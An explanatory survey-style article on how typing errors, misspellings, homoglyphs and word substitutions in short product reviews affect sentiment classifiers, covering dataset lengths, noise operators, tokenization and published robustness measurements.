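# How typos and word substitutions in short product reviews affect text classifiers

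## Short reviews and the classifiers that read them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Shops, review sites and market researchers run classifiers on customer reviews, most often to separate praise from complaint, a task known as sentiment analysis. Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks* that shoppers consult other people's opinions before they buy, companies use those opinions to find out what to improve, and there are now so many that both groups need them summarized.

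Shoppers can tell that the review "Terrible battery, died after two days" is negative, even if "Terrible" is changed to "Terible" or "Awful", but a classifier sometimes mislabels the changed version. A perturbation is a small change that should not alter a text's meaning or correct label. "Terible" is a character edit, which inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters inside a word. "Awful" is a word substitution, which replaces a whole word, usually with a near-synonym. Changing one word in this six-word review changes 17% of its words.

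A classifier takes in text and returns a label with a confidence score. For the battery review, a classifier with two labels might return "negative" with a confidence of 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for "positive". In most neural networks, these numbers come from a final step called the softmax. It takes a raw score z for each label, computes e^z, and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are all positive and add up to one. With two labels, the predicted label changes when its confidence drops below 0.5. A perturbation can therefore lower the confidence a good deal without changing the label.

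### From stars to labels

A classifier usually learns from labeled examples, often hundreds of thousands of them. Paying people to label that many reviews is expensive, so most dataset builders use the star ratings that customers already gave. One or two stars become "negative", and four or five become "positive".

Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, left three-star reviews out of Amazon Review Polarity, a widely used set of product reviews, because some are not obviously positive or negative. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, kept three-star reviews under a third label, "neutral".

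Using star ratings as labels avoids having people read and label each review, but the ratings can be unreliable. Pang and Lee (2005) noted in *Seeing stars* that a restrained writer's high praise can look lukewarm, that people rate inconsistently, and that the text may not support the rating at all. They also tested whether they could pick the more favourable of two film reviews by the same author with the ratings removed. They were always right when the ratings differed by at least a star and a half, but only 69% of the time when they differed by half a star. Human readers thus judge large differences in rating more reliably than small ones, which is a decent argument for using only two labels.

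Some labels in review datasets are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and then showed flagged texts to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. They estimated that 3.9% of the labels were wrong in a set of Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, and 2.9% in IMDB, a set of film reviews. Both figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the texts that the algorithm didn't flag.

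Looser disagreement between stars and text is more common. *Fault in your stars* (2017) reports a manual check of 8,600 Android app reviews, about 20% of which had a rating that did not match the text. Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, found a mismatch in 18.6% of 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. However, a classifier labelled the texts in the second study, and it had been right on only 83% of 300 hand-labelled reviews, so its mistakes could account for much of the mismatch.

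More than half of the mismatches involved three-star reviews, which a two-label dataset leaves out. Direct contradictions (praise with one or two stars, or complaints with four or five) made up 11% of the mismatches, or about 2% of all the reviews. Similarly, hotel reviews whose score and text disagree tend to mix good points with bad ones, according to *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017).

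Wrong labels do limited harm to experiments with perturbations. A few per cent of wrong labels can obscure a one-point difference between two classifiers, but they cannot account for the drops of fifty points or more that some attacks cause.

### The datasets and their lengths

The effect of changing one word depends partly on the length of the review, and average review length differs by a factor of eight across the common test sets. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) counted a mean of 83 words and a median of 74 in Amazon Review Polarity, and a mean of 130 in Yelp Polarity, which holds reviews of restaurants and other local businesses. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a mean of 152 for Yelp Polarity. Such gaps can arise when only one program counts punctuation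 marks as words, or when researchers count different samples.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) limited their Yelp reviews to those with at most 50 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). These reviews average 34 words.

Most of the very short texts in this field are about films. Pang and Lee collected 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, each usually a single sentence from a critic's review, and gave each snippet the label of the review it came from. Kim (2014) reports an average length of 20 words in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, but other published figures are as high as 32.

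Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, turned the same material into the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 11,855 sentences of about 19 words. They had three people rate each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a sliding scale instead of using the critics' verdicts. These readers rated many sentences as neutral, which shows a weakness in the older labels, because a sentence from a favourable review can be labelled "positive" without containing any praise.

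| Dataset | Kind of text | Average words | One word as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Polarity | Reviews of local businesses | 130 or 152 | 0.7–0.8% |
| Amazon Review Polarity | Product reviews | 83 | 1.2% |
| Yelp, at most 50 tokens | Reviews of local businesses | 34 | 2.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Critics' sentences about films | 20 to 32 | 3–5% |
| SST | Critics' sentences about films | 19 | 5% |
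| CR | Customer reviews of products | 17 to 19 | 5–6% |
| The battery review | Product review | 6 | 17% |

The reviews in Rotten Tomatoes and SST resemble short product reviews mainly in length. Professional critics wrote them, and the samples on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* include phrases unlikely to appear in a customer's complaint, such as "illuminating if overly talky documentary". Xu and colleagues found film reviews more descriptive and more ambiguous in sentiment than restaurant reviews, which were more direct and used polarising words such as "awesome" and "awful". Results on critics' prose may therefore not carry over to customer reviews, even those of similar length.

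The product-review set has the opposite defect, because Zhang and LeCun kept only Amazon reviews of between 100 and 1,014 characters. They would have excluded the 37-character battery review and every other review that short.

They also balanced the set, with two million positive and two million negative reviews, although about 60% of the original 34.7 million had five stars. Ouyang and colleagues left their sample of 983 Amazon reviews unbalanced, and about 90% were positive. A program that always answered "positive" would score about 90% on that sample and 50% on the balanced set, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of positive reviews.

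The closest match to short product reviews is CR, a small set of roughly 3,800 annotated customer reviews of products such as cameras and MP3 players. *Self-Adaptive Hierarchical Sentence Model* (2015) reports an average length of 17 words, and Kim reports 19. Gao et al., Jin et al. and Xu et al. all tested their attacks on other data.

### Four kinds of classifier

Word-vocabulary networks use a fixed dictionary that gives each word its own vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in all later calculations. Kim's network slides small filters over the sentence in windows of three, four or five words. Each filter multiplies the numbers in the window by its own weights, and only its highest result for the whole sentence goes to the softmax, so one strong phrase can determine the label. Another common design, the LSTM, processes the words in order and updates a running summary. In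 all these networks, words outside the dictionary share a single entry, "unknown". Gao and colleagues describe this as a weakness, because a misspelled word usually gets that entry.

Subword models have a vocabulary of whole words and word fragments, and can build rare words from the fragments. The best-known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it on a large body of general text, and users then adjust it to their own labelled reviews. The version that Jin and colleagues tested has 110 million parameters (the values set during training). It correctly classified 97% of a sample of unaltered Yelp reviews, but only 86% of a sample of film snippets. BERT is old for the field, but related models are still in use. Abaiyan and colleagues chose one of them, RoBERTa, for their study of tourist reviews in 2026.

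Character models process text as individual characters instead of words. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) gave their network up to 1,014 characters from an alphabet of 70, and suggested that misspellings "may be naturally learnt". Trained on millions of Amazon reviews, their best version mislabelled 4.9% of the test reviews in Amazon Review Polarity, against 8.0% for the best of the older methods, which count words and short phrases. On the smaller Yelp Polarity set, the phrase-counting method was slightly more accurate. Byte models process the numerical codes that computers use to store characters.

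Prompted large language models need only an instruction, not labelled reviews. Ouyang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether a product review was positive, negative or neutral. The output of such a classifier depends on the wording of the prompt and on the underlying model, which the provider can change. With the same settings, the December 2023 version was worse at recognising neutral reviews than the June version. A one-word answer also lacks a confidence score unless the provider supplies the probabilities separately.

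### Accident, attack and access

Perturbations can be random or adversarial. Random noise does not depend on how the classifier responds. It includes slips of the thumb and letter swaps made by a script in randomly chosen words. An attacker chooses an adversarial perturbation because it changes the classifier's output. If F is the classifier and x is the original review, the attacker looks for an altered review x′ that stays close to x but has F(x′) ≠ F(x). Gao and colleagues measure closeness by the number of single-character changes, while Jin and colleagues require a minimum score for similarity of meaning.

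How much typos reduce a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which words they change. Gao and colleagues attacked a word-based LSTM on Amazon Review Polarity, allowing up to 30 single-character changes per review. Changes to random words lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.9%, while changes to the words that mattered most to the prediction lowered it to 36.2%. Both runs used the same type of edit and the same limit, so the difference comes only from which words were changed. Neither figure shows the effect of a single typo, since 30 changes is a lot for reviews that average 83 words.

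An attacker needs some information about the classifier to choose edits well. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the classifier's parameters and its gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the output, as is normally the case with a commercial service that runs on someone else's servers.

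However, black-box attacks differ in how much of the classifier's output they use. The attack by Jin and colleagues uses the confidence scores as well as the labels, so it can detect when a change brings the review closer to the threshold without changing the label. Xu and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker sees only the label. This makes the search much harder, because most single changes leave the label the same.

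A customer who types the battery review on a phone in a hurry isn't trying to influence the classifier, and the resulting errors are roughly random, although real typing errors follow patterns. A seller who wants a better rating summary has a reason to mislead the classifier, but would normally have only black-box access to it. Sellers usually cannot edit what customers post, so they would have to use texts that they write, pay for or republish. Such a text might be a complaint that the classifier counts as praise, or apparent praise of a rival's product that it counts as a complaint.

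The third party is a tester at the company that runs the classifier, who can look inside the model and wants to find its failures before anyone else does. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues list making a model more robust as one of the two motives for constructing adversarial examples. Testers have to decide whether to imitate an ordinary reviewer who makes typos or someone trying to fool the classifier. Random noise, if it resembles real typing, gives an estimate of how many ordinary reviews the system mislabels. A search for the worst edit measures how many it would mislabel if a determined person chose the changes, and in Gao and colleagues' figures the two results can differ by more than fifty points.

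## How typing errors and informal spelling are simulated

Estimating how many ordinary reviews a classifier mislabels requires labelled reviews that contain typing errors, which are hard to find. Most researchers therefore use a program to add errors to a copy of a clean, labelled dataset, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) explain in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. The copy keeps the original labels, and the harm is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the two versions.

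### The operators

An operator is a rule for making one kind of change. The program applies it to a randomly chosen letter or word.

| Operator | What it does | The battery review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-letter swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters | Terrible battrey, died after two days |
| Deletion | Removes a letter | Terible battery, died after two days |
| Insertion | Adds a letter | Terrible battkery, died after two days |
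| Random replacement | Puts any other letter in place of one | Terrible baqtery, died after two days |
| Neighbouring-key replacement | Uses a letter from a nearby key | Terrivle battery, died after two days |
| Scrambling | Shuffles all but the first and last letters | Tirelbre battery, died after two days |
| Scanning confusion | Uses a character that a scanner might misread | Terrib1e battery, died after two days |
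| Homophone | Uses a word that sounds the same | Terrible battery, dyed after two days |
| Removed space | Joins two words | Terrible battery, diedafter two days |
| Word dropout | Removes a word | Terrible battery, after two days |
| Word repetition | Doubles a word | Terrible battery battery, died after two days |

Free software supplies most of these simulations. *TextFlint*, a toolkit by Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), has 20 general-purpose operators. *Dynaboard* (2021), a platform for comparing models, uses seven of them, including keyboard slips and scanning errors. The comparison methods in *AugGPT* (2023) come from two similar libraries.

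Most of the character edits produce strings that are not words. A spell checker would miss "dyed" because it is a correctly spelled word, and a deletion can also produce a real word by accident ("died" without its "e" is "did"). Scrambling seldom turns one word into another. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) searched a large collection of British texts for words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". Such words made up 0.12% of the distinct words, although some, like "from" and "there", are very common.

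Two programs can also implement the same operator differently. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced a "d" with any of the six letters around it on the keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, allowed only "s" and "f", because typists slip sideways more often than up or down. Their program never changes the first letter of a word, and it changes later letters and longer words more often. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It could therefore turn "battery" into "batteyr" but not "battrey".

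English-speaking raters judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from this program natural, against 4.8 out of 15 from a version that ignored the keyboard. The extra realism may matter less for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues did not test reviews, but they tested a 2025 language model, Qwen3-4B, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which, like sentiment analysis, means choosing among a few labels. Realistic and crude typos did about equal harm on that task, but crude typos did significantly more harm on mathematical word problems.

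### What "10% noise" means

Researchers usually state the amount of noise as a percentage, which can refer to characters or to words. Suppose a program changes each character independently with probability p. A word of L letters stays intact only if every letter does, which has probability (1 − p)^L, so the program damages the word with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

"10% noise" by character, where the program changes each character independently with probability 0.10, damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). That is about four times as many as "10% noise" by word. To damage only 10% of five-letter words, the program would have to change about 2% of characters.

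In the battery review, altering each character with probability 0.10 damages "Terrible" 57% of the time and "two" 27% of the time. It damages an average of 2.5 of the six words and leaves the whole review intact 4% of the time. Damaging each word with probability 0.10 instead affects an average of 0.6 words and leaves the review intact 53% of the time.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced either characters or words in Wikipedia text and measured how far the output of GPT-2, an older text generator, moved from its output on clean text. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing 5% of characters moved the output by 0.54, while replacing 5% of words moved it by 0.21. Replacing 30% of words moved it by 0.57, about as much as replacing 5% of characters. If each character has a 5% chance of being replaced, about 23% of five-letter words are damaged (1 − 0.95⁵).

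The same conversion helps interpret the results of Kumar and colleagues, who replaced a fixed share of characters with ones from neighbouring keys. They tested BERT on IMDB's film reviews and on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, which contains sentences by film critics. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "positive" labels that are correct with the share of positive texts that the classifier finds.

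| Characters replaced | Five-letter words damaged (from the formula) | F1 on SST-2 | F1 on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Both the training data and the test data contain the noise, so the table does not show how noise affects a classifier trained on clean reviews. The table also shows an average case, since the harm depends on which words contain the typos, as *Adv-BERT* (2020) confirms for BERT.

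Very short reviews may also receive no typos at all. Zhao and colleagues multiply the number of words by the noise rate and round to the nearest whole number, so at 10%, a six-word review gets one typo while a four-word review gets none. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and found that about a tenth had fewer than four words. Zhao's method would leave all of those unchanged at a 10% noise rate.

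### How people actually misspell

Older studies of human errors partly support the basic operators. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* summarises several of them. By the 1960s, researchers had found that a large share of misspelled words contain a single insertion, deletion, replacement or swap. In 40,000 words of text-telephone conversations, 27% of the misspellings involved an adjacent key, and 2% followed the sound of the word ("becuz", "rite").

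School essays by 15-year-olds contained 4,218 errors in 170,016 words, or 2.5% (the summary misprints this as 0.25%). In about 40% of these errors, the student wrote a real word other than the intended one. Most methods that simulate typos by editing characters produce such errors only by accident.

Reviews contain both typing slips and spelling mistakes. *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (2020) gives the examples "sharr" for "share" and "pritty" for "pretty", and attributes such errors to typing on phones. An operator that replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key could produce "sharr", because "r" is next to "e", but not "pritty", which looks like an attempt to spell the word by ear.

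One way to include errors of the second sort is to insert real misspellings from a list into clean text. Sperduti and Moreo's survey calls the result hybrid noise. For example, *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) uses a list from the publisher of the Oxford Dictionaries. Another way is to have people make the errors. In one question-answering experiment that the survey describes, volunteers retyped the questions and could not correct their mistakes.

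No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of words that customers misspell in product reviews. Meng and colleagues come closest, with an automatic checker that flagged misspellings in over half of their 1,000 reviews and other typographical errors in 15%. If every review had the average length of 30 words and errors were independent, a 50% chance of at least one misspelling per review would mean that customers misspell about 2.3% of words. In a subsample of 25 reviews, the checker found 1.12 mistakes of all kinds per review, or about 3 per 100 words.

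Both estimates depend on the checker, and checkers are unreliable. Two common ones scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on the spelling errors in the *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019), a collection of corrections people made on a software-hosting site. A checker may also flag brand names customers spelled correctly. Hand counts of health-forum posts were much lower. A study in the *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018) found that 0.39% of tokens were misspelled in one set of 250 posts and 0.31% in another, not counting real words used wrongly.

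The true rate for product reviews is probably between these figures. Even a rate of 3% would be far below the 41% of five-letter words that 10% character noise damages. Kumar and colleagues call their noise model "very realistic". That may be fair for the kind of error, but the higher settings produce more errors than is realistic for reviews.

Real error rates also vary with star rating. Meng and colleagues found the most errors per sentence in two- and three-star reviews and suggest that customers write these more casually. A program that adds typos to all reviews at the same rate therefore puts too few in these reviews, which are often the hardest to classify.

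In most comparisons the survey covers, artificial misspellings did more harm than natural ones. One likely reason is that people repeat the same mistakes, so a model may have seen them in its training text. But these comparisons come mainly from translation and question answering.

### Informal spelling that carries opinion

Customers also use nonstandard spelling on purpose. A tenth of the Amazon reviews in Meng and colleagues' sample used capitals for emphasis, as in "LOVE" or "DO NOT", and some contained "!!!", "lol" or "kinda". An angrier customer might have written "TERRIBLE battery!!! died after two days lol". The capitals and exclamation marks strengthen the complaint for a human reader, but the missing comma makes no difference.

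According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, a study of Reddit and Twitter posts found that word vectors captured intentional misspellings such as "goooood" better than accidental ones. The study's explanation was that people stretch words in predictable places to mark sentiment, while typos can occur anywhere.

Cleaning such text can remove information. *Given Users Recommendations Based on Reviews on Yelp* (2021) describes a program that shortened runs of repeated letters before correcting the spelling, because its spell checker could suggest only words within an edit distance of two. "Sooo" is two deletions away from "so", but "soooooo" is five away, and the program deleted words it could not correct. Shortening and deletion both remove the emphasis from the classifier's input.

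Random operators imitate these habits badly. A program that capitalises a random word might produce "Terrible battery, died AFTER two days", whereas a customer would be more likely to capitalise "terrible". Kumar and colleagues list slang and emojis as noise, and some translation researchers have simulated such noise by inserting emoticons at random. A thumbs-down after "died after two days" repeats the complaint, but a smiley makes it sound sarcastic. An inserted emoji can change the sentiment, so the original label may no longer be correct.

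### Testing the operators one at a time

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, measured the effect of each operator separately. They tested BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and XLNet, and ELMo, an LSTM that builds its word representations from characters. They trained the models on clean text and added noise only to the test set. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on critics' sentences from SST, with at most one change per sentence.

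| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| Verb tense | 90.1 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Singular or plural verb | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 84.6 |
| Word repetition | 87.6 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 80.6 |
| Negation* | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 75.4 |
| Adjacent-letter swap | 78.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Letter repetition | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| Letter insertion | 77.1 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
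| Upper or lower case | 76.7 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Word order | 76.4 | 77.5 | 83.8 | 65.9 |
| Letter deletion | 75.6 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Neighbouring-key replacement | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Word deletion* | 73.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Synonym* | 67.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Common misspelling | 62.0 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 |

*\* 200 hand-checked sentences*

Moradi and Samwald say the task has five labels, from very negative to very positive, but accuracies above 90% are typical of the two-label version.

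Character edits lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by 17 to 18 points on average, and ELMo's by only 11. Doubling a word did little harm to the first three. The worst results came from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, although natural errors generally do less damage than artificial ones. Part of the reason may be that these misspellings can differ from the correct word by more than one letter.

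The losses Moradi and Samwald report are suspiciously large for a single change. BERT lost 17.4 points on average with one character edit, but only 21.3 with up to four. If one random typo changed the label of about one sentence in six, three more should have lowered the score much further. In Kumar and colleagues' test on similar sentences, BERT's F1 fell by only 0.03 when they replaced 2.5% of the characters, or two to three letters in a typical sentence. Their noisy training data may explain some of the difference. Moradi and Samwald's ranking of the operators is probably more reliable than the size of the losses.

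They checked the output of three word-level operators by hand because these can change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "not a good battery" turns a complaint into praise. Negation adds or removes a "not" to change the label deliberately and test whether the model's answer changes accordingly, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used here. A synonym can fit the wrong meaning of a word, since a "cheap" phone case may be inexpensive or shoddy. Some of the automatic synonyms were hardly English, such as "diam" for "diameter".

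Three annotators corrected the labels and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable examples per dataset. This took about a minute per text. With so few examples, each accuracy figure for these operators has a margin of error of about six points, so the table is weak evidence that BERT handles synonyms worse than RoBERTa does.

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to compare altered texts from all their tasks with the originals. Participants found that 94% of the texts with character edits, repeated words or either of the two verb changes were understandable and kept their meaning. Of the texts altered by word deletion, synonyms, negation or changed word order, 39% still made sense and matched the original label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% were meaningless.

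Changed word order was in the riskier group, but nobody filtered those texts before the accuracy test, so some of the "errors" in that row of the table were made on sentences that people could not understand.

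## Why one changed letter can alter what the classifier reads

A classifier calculates with numbers, so a program must first convert the review into them. In most models, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each number. "Terrible" and "terible" differ by one letter, but nothing in this procedure makes their vectors similar. The table shows what happens to the word in four kinds of model.

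| Model reads | "terrible" | "terible" | "terrible" with a Cyrillic "е" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | terrible | unknown | unknown |
| Subwords* | terrible | te + rib + le | t + е + rr + ible |
| Characters | 8 characters | 7 of the same characters | 8 characters, one of them different |
| Bytes | 8 bytes | 7 of the same bytes | 9 bytes, two of them new |

*\* Illustrative splits*

### Unknown words and broken words

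A word-vocabulary network treats "terible" as "unknown", just as it does "excelent" or an unfamiliar brand name, so the word's sentiment is lost. The network may still label the battery review correctly because the review also contains "died after two days". If the whole review is "Terible battery", the only word the network recognizes is "battery". Longer texts usually have more recognizable words left, which may be why noise in up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected in an older classification study that Sperduti and Moreo describe.

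BERT's tokenizer finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts that piece off and repeats the search on the rest. Kumar and colleagues print its output for some film reviews. "Nature" is a single token, but "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "hee". In an example from *Adv-BERT*, "inspird" becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd".

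Most recent language models split text with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It joins neighbouring pieces in an order learned from a large body of text, so common words end up whole. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenizers split "doctro", a typo for "doctor". GPT-4o's produces "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro".

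It is unclear whether misleading word pieces are worse for a classifier than an unknown word. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy on sentences by film critics from 92.9% to 70.3%, while the accuracy of an older network that used whole-word vectors fell only from 85.4% to 79.0%. The comparison is unfair to BERT because the typos were in the words that mattered most to BERT.

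Kumar and colleagues fed BERT whole words instead of word pieces. On a test of sentence similarity, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.69 on clean text, and from 0.65 to 0.41 when 10% of the characters were wrong. The drop was nearly as large without typos as with them, so most of it probably comes from giving BERT a form of input it was not trained on.

### When the pieces do harm

Kumar and colleagues attribute the errors to the meanings of the pieces that a misspelled word is split into. BERT can work out the meaning of "communicates" from "communicate" and "s", but it cannot work out "nature" from "nat", "ue" and "e", the pieces of the typo "natuee". Splitting a word is not always harmful. BERT's tokenizer also splits the correctly spelled "adversarial" into "ad", "vers", "aria" and "l", but BERT can learn what that sequence means because it recurs in ordinary text.

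The type of typo matters for the same reason. An extra letter at the end of "robustness" leaves the pieces "robust" and "ness" in place and adds an "s". In *Adv-BERT*'s tests, added letters did the least harm, and letters replaced by hitting the wrong key did the most.

Some pieces are themselves rare. Byte-pair encoding has to create "includ" before it can build "include" and "including", and this leftover stays in the vocabulary although correct text seldom needs it. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 4% to 10% of the English entries in six widely used vocabularies as such leftovers. A model gets little training on them, and a typo can make them appear. For example, "asssembly" can become "ass" and "sembly".

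Sun and colleagues changed 10,000 questions so that each contained such a leftover. The score of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 language model, fell by 1.8 points out of about 81. When they removed the leftovers from the vocabulary, which forced the tokenizer to split the words differently, the loss was 0.8 points, so the leftovers accounted for about half of the original small loss.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether errors that break up more words do more harm. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model, 100 school maths problems with different kinds of error. Simulated scanning errors broke up more words than letter swaps did, but the model solved 91% of the problems with scanning errors and 79% with letter swaps, compared with 95% without errors. They attribute the difference to the familiar pieces that scanning errors leave. On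 yes-or-no questions about a passage, a task closer to classification, none of the errors lowered accuracy.

A typo can do harm without splitting a word into several tokens, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in calling splitting "necessary but not sufficient" for harm. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models got it wrong, although both words are whole tokens. "Dyed" for "died" in the battery review is the same kind of substitution.

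A damaged word also affects how the model processes the rest of the text. Language models and BERT use a step called attention, which determines how much each token contributes to the vectors of the others. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged words often received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text. They then repaired parts of the calculation in four smaller models working on maths problems. Restoring the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the damaged words in place significantly lowered accuracy in three of the four. Restoring both the pattern and the words' original vectors recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three. However, maths problems are an extreme case, because a number often appears only once and the model cannot guess it from the context.

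### Characters, bytes and lookalikes

A character model given "terible" still receives seven of the eight characters in "terrible", in their original order. The later letters move one place to the left, which matters little to a network whose filters slide along the text. Replacing a letter changes one position, and swapping two letters changes two. The same is true of byte models on unaccented English text, where each letter is one byte. The model still has to learn that the altered sequence means the same as the original, but most of the characters are unchanged.

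Homoglyphs are different because a human reader can't see the change. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look alike in most fonts, but Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, assigns them the numbers 101 and 1077. If the Cyrillic letter replaces an "e" in "terrible", the word still looks correctly spelled, but it no longer matches the entry in a word-based network's vocabulary. A byte model receives two unfamiliar bytes in place of one familiar byte. Customers rarely type homoglyphs by accident, although copying text between systems can introduce them.

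### A curve for the decline

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how quickly models' performance declines as noise increases. Nine of the models produce sentence embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when sentences have similar meanings. They scored these models by how well the closeness of two vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were.

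They used four types of random noise: character noise (replacement with random characters), word dropout, keyboard typos and scanning errors.

The noise rate ε is the share of characters or words affected, from 0 to 0.5. If ρ(ε) is the model's score at that rate, the curve is

ρ(ε)/ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A).

The left side is the share of the clean score that remains. The decay rate k determines how fast the score falls, and 1 − A is the share that remains however much noise is added. For the nine embedding models, A was about 1, so their scores fall towards zero and the curve reduces to e^(−kε).

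Across all nine models, the decay rate k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 with word dropout and from 5.68 to 8.70 with character noise. At ε = 0.1, a decay rate of 1.5 leaves e^(−0.15), or 86%, of the clean score.

| Noise at ε = 0.1 | Score left according to the formula | Score left as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Word dropout | 85–87% | 87–89% |
| Character noise | 42–57% | 51–63% |

The formula overestimates the loss at this noise rate, by up to nine points for character noise, because k summarises the whole curve. For word dropout, Tao and colleagues got a better fit by raising kε to the power 1.18. A power above 1 means the decline starts slowly and then speeds up, which is consistent with the measured scores. Tao and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as showing that the first few missing words do the most damage.

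The other 18 models were language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For these, Tao and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the next token after clean and after noisy text. The difference can range from 0 (identical probabilities) to 0.69. With 10% character noise, it ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for two of the largest models, so larger models were no more resistant to noise by this measure. In a smaller group of these models, the difference averaged 0.30 with character noise and 0.17 with word dropout.

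Models also differed more from one another under character noise than under word dropout. Among the embedding models, the standard deviation of the curves was 14.2% of their mean with character noise and 2.2% with word dropout. Among the language models, it was 4.8% and 2.0%.

The shared response to word dropout comes from training. Tao and colleagues trained eight models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to give related sentences similar vectors. The models' decay rates ranged from 2.1 to 9.7 before this training and from 1.41 to 1.57 after it. Developers of review classifiers usually train BERT on labels instead, so their classifiers may not have a decay rate near 1.5.

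### How much of the gap is dose

Tao and colleagues attribute the gap between character noise and word dropout to tokenization. They counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the noisy token sequence back into the clean one. At the same noise rate, character noise required 4 to 10 times as many as word dropout.

However, character noise at a 10% rate damages about four times as many five-letter words as word dropout removes at the same rate. The token disturbance from character noise was 6 to 10 times as large, so each damaged word accounted for only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much disturbance as each missing word. Tao and colleagues' figures for single edits roughly agree, with one changed character altering 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one removed word altering 1.0 to 1.7.

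The comparison of scores also changes when character noise and word deletion affect the same share of words. At ε = 0.021, where character noise damages about 10% of five-letter words, the formula predicts that a model keeps 83% to 89% of its clean score, compared with about 86% when 10% of the words are missing. On this rough calculation, misspelling a word lowers an embedding model's score about as much as deleting it. Moradi and Samwald's tests on critics' sentences gave a similar result, with one deleted letter lowering BERT's accuracy nearly as much as one deleted word.

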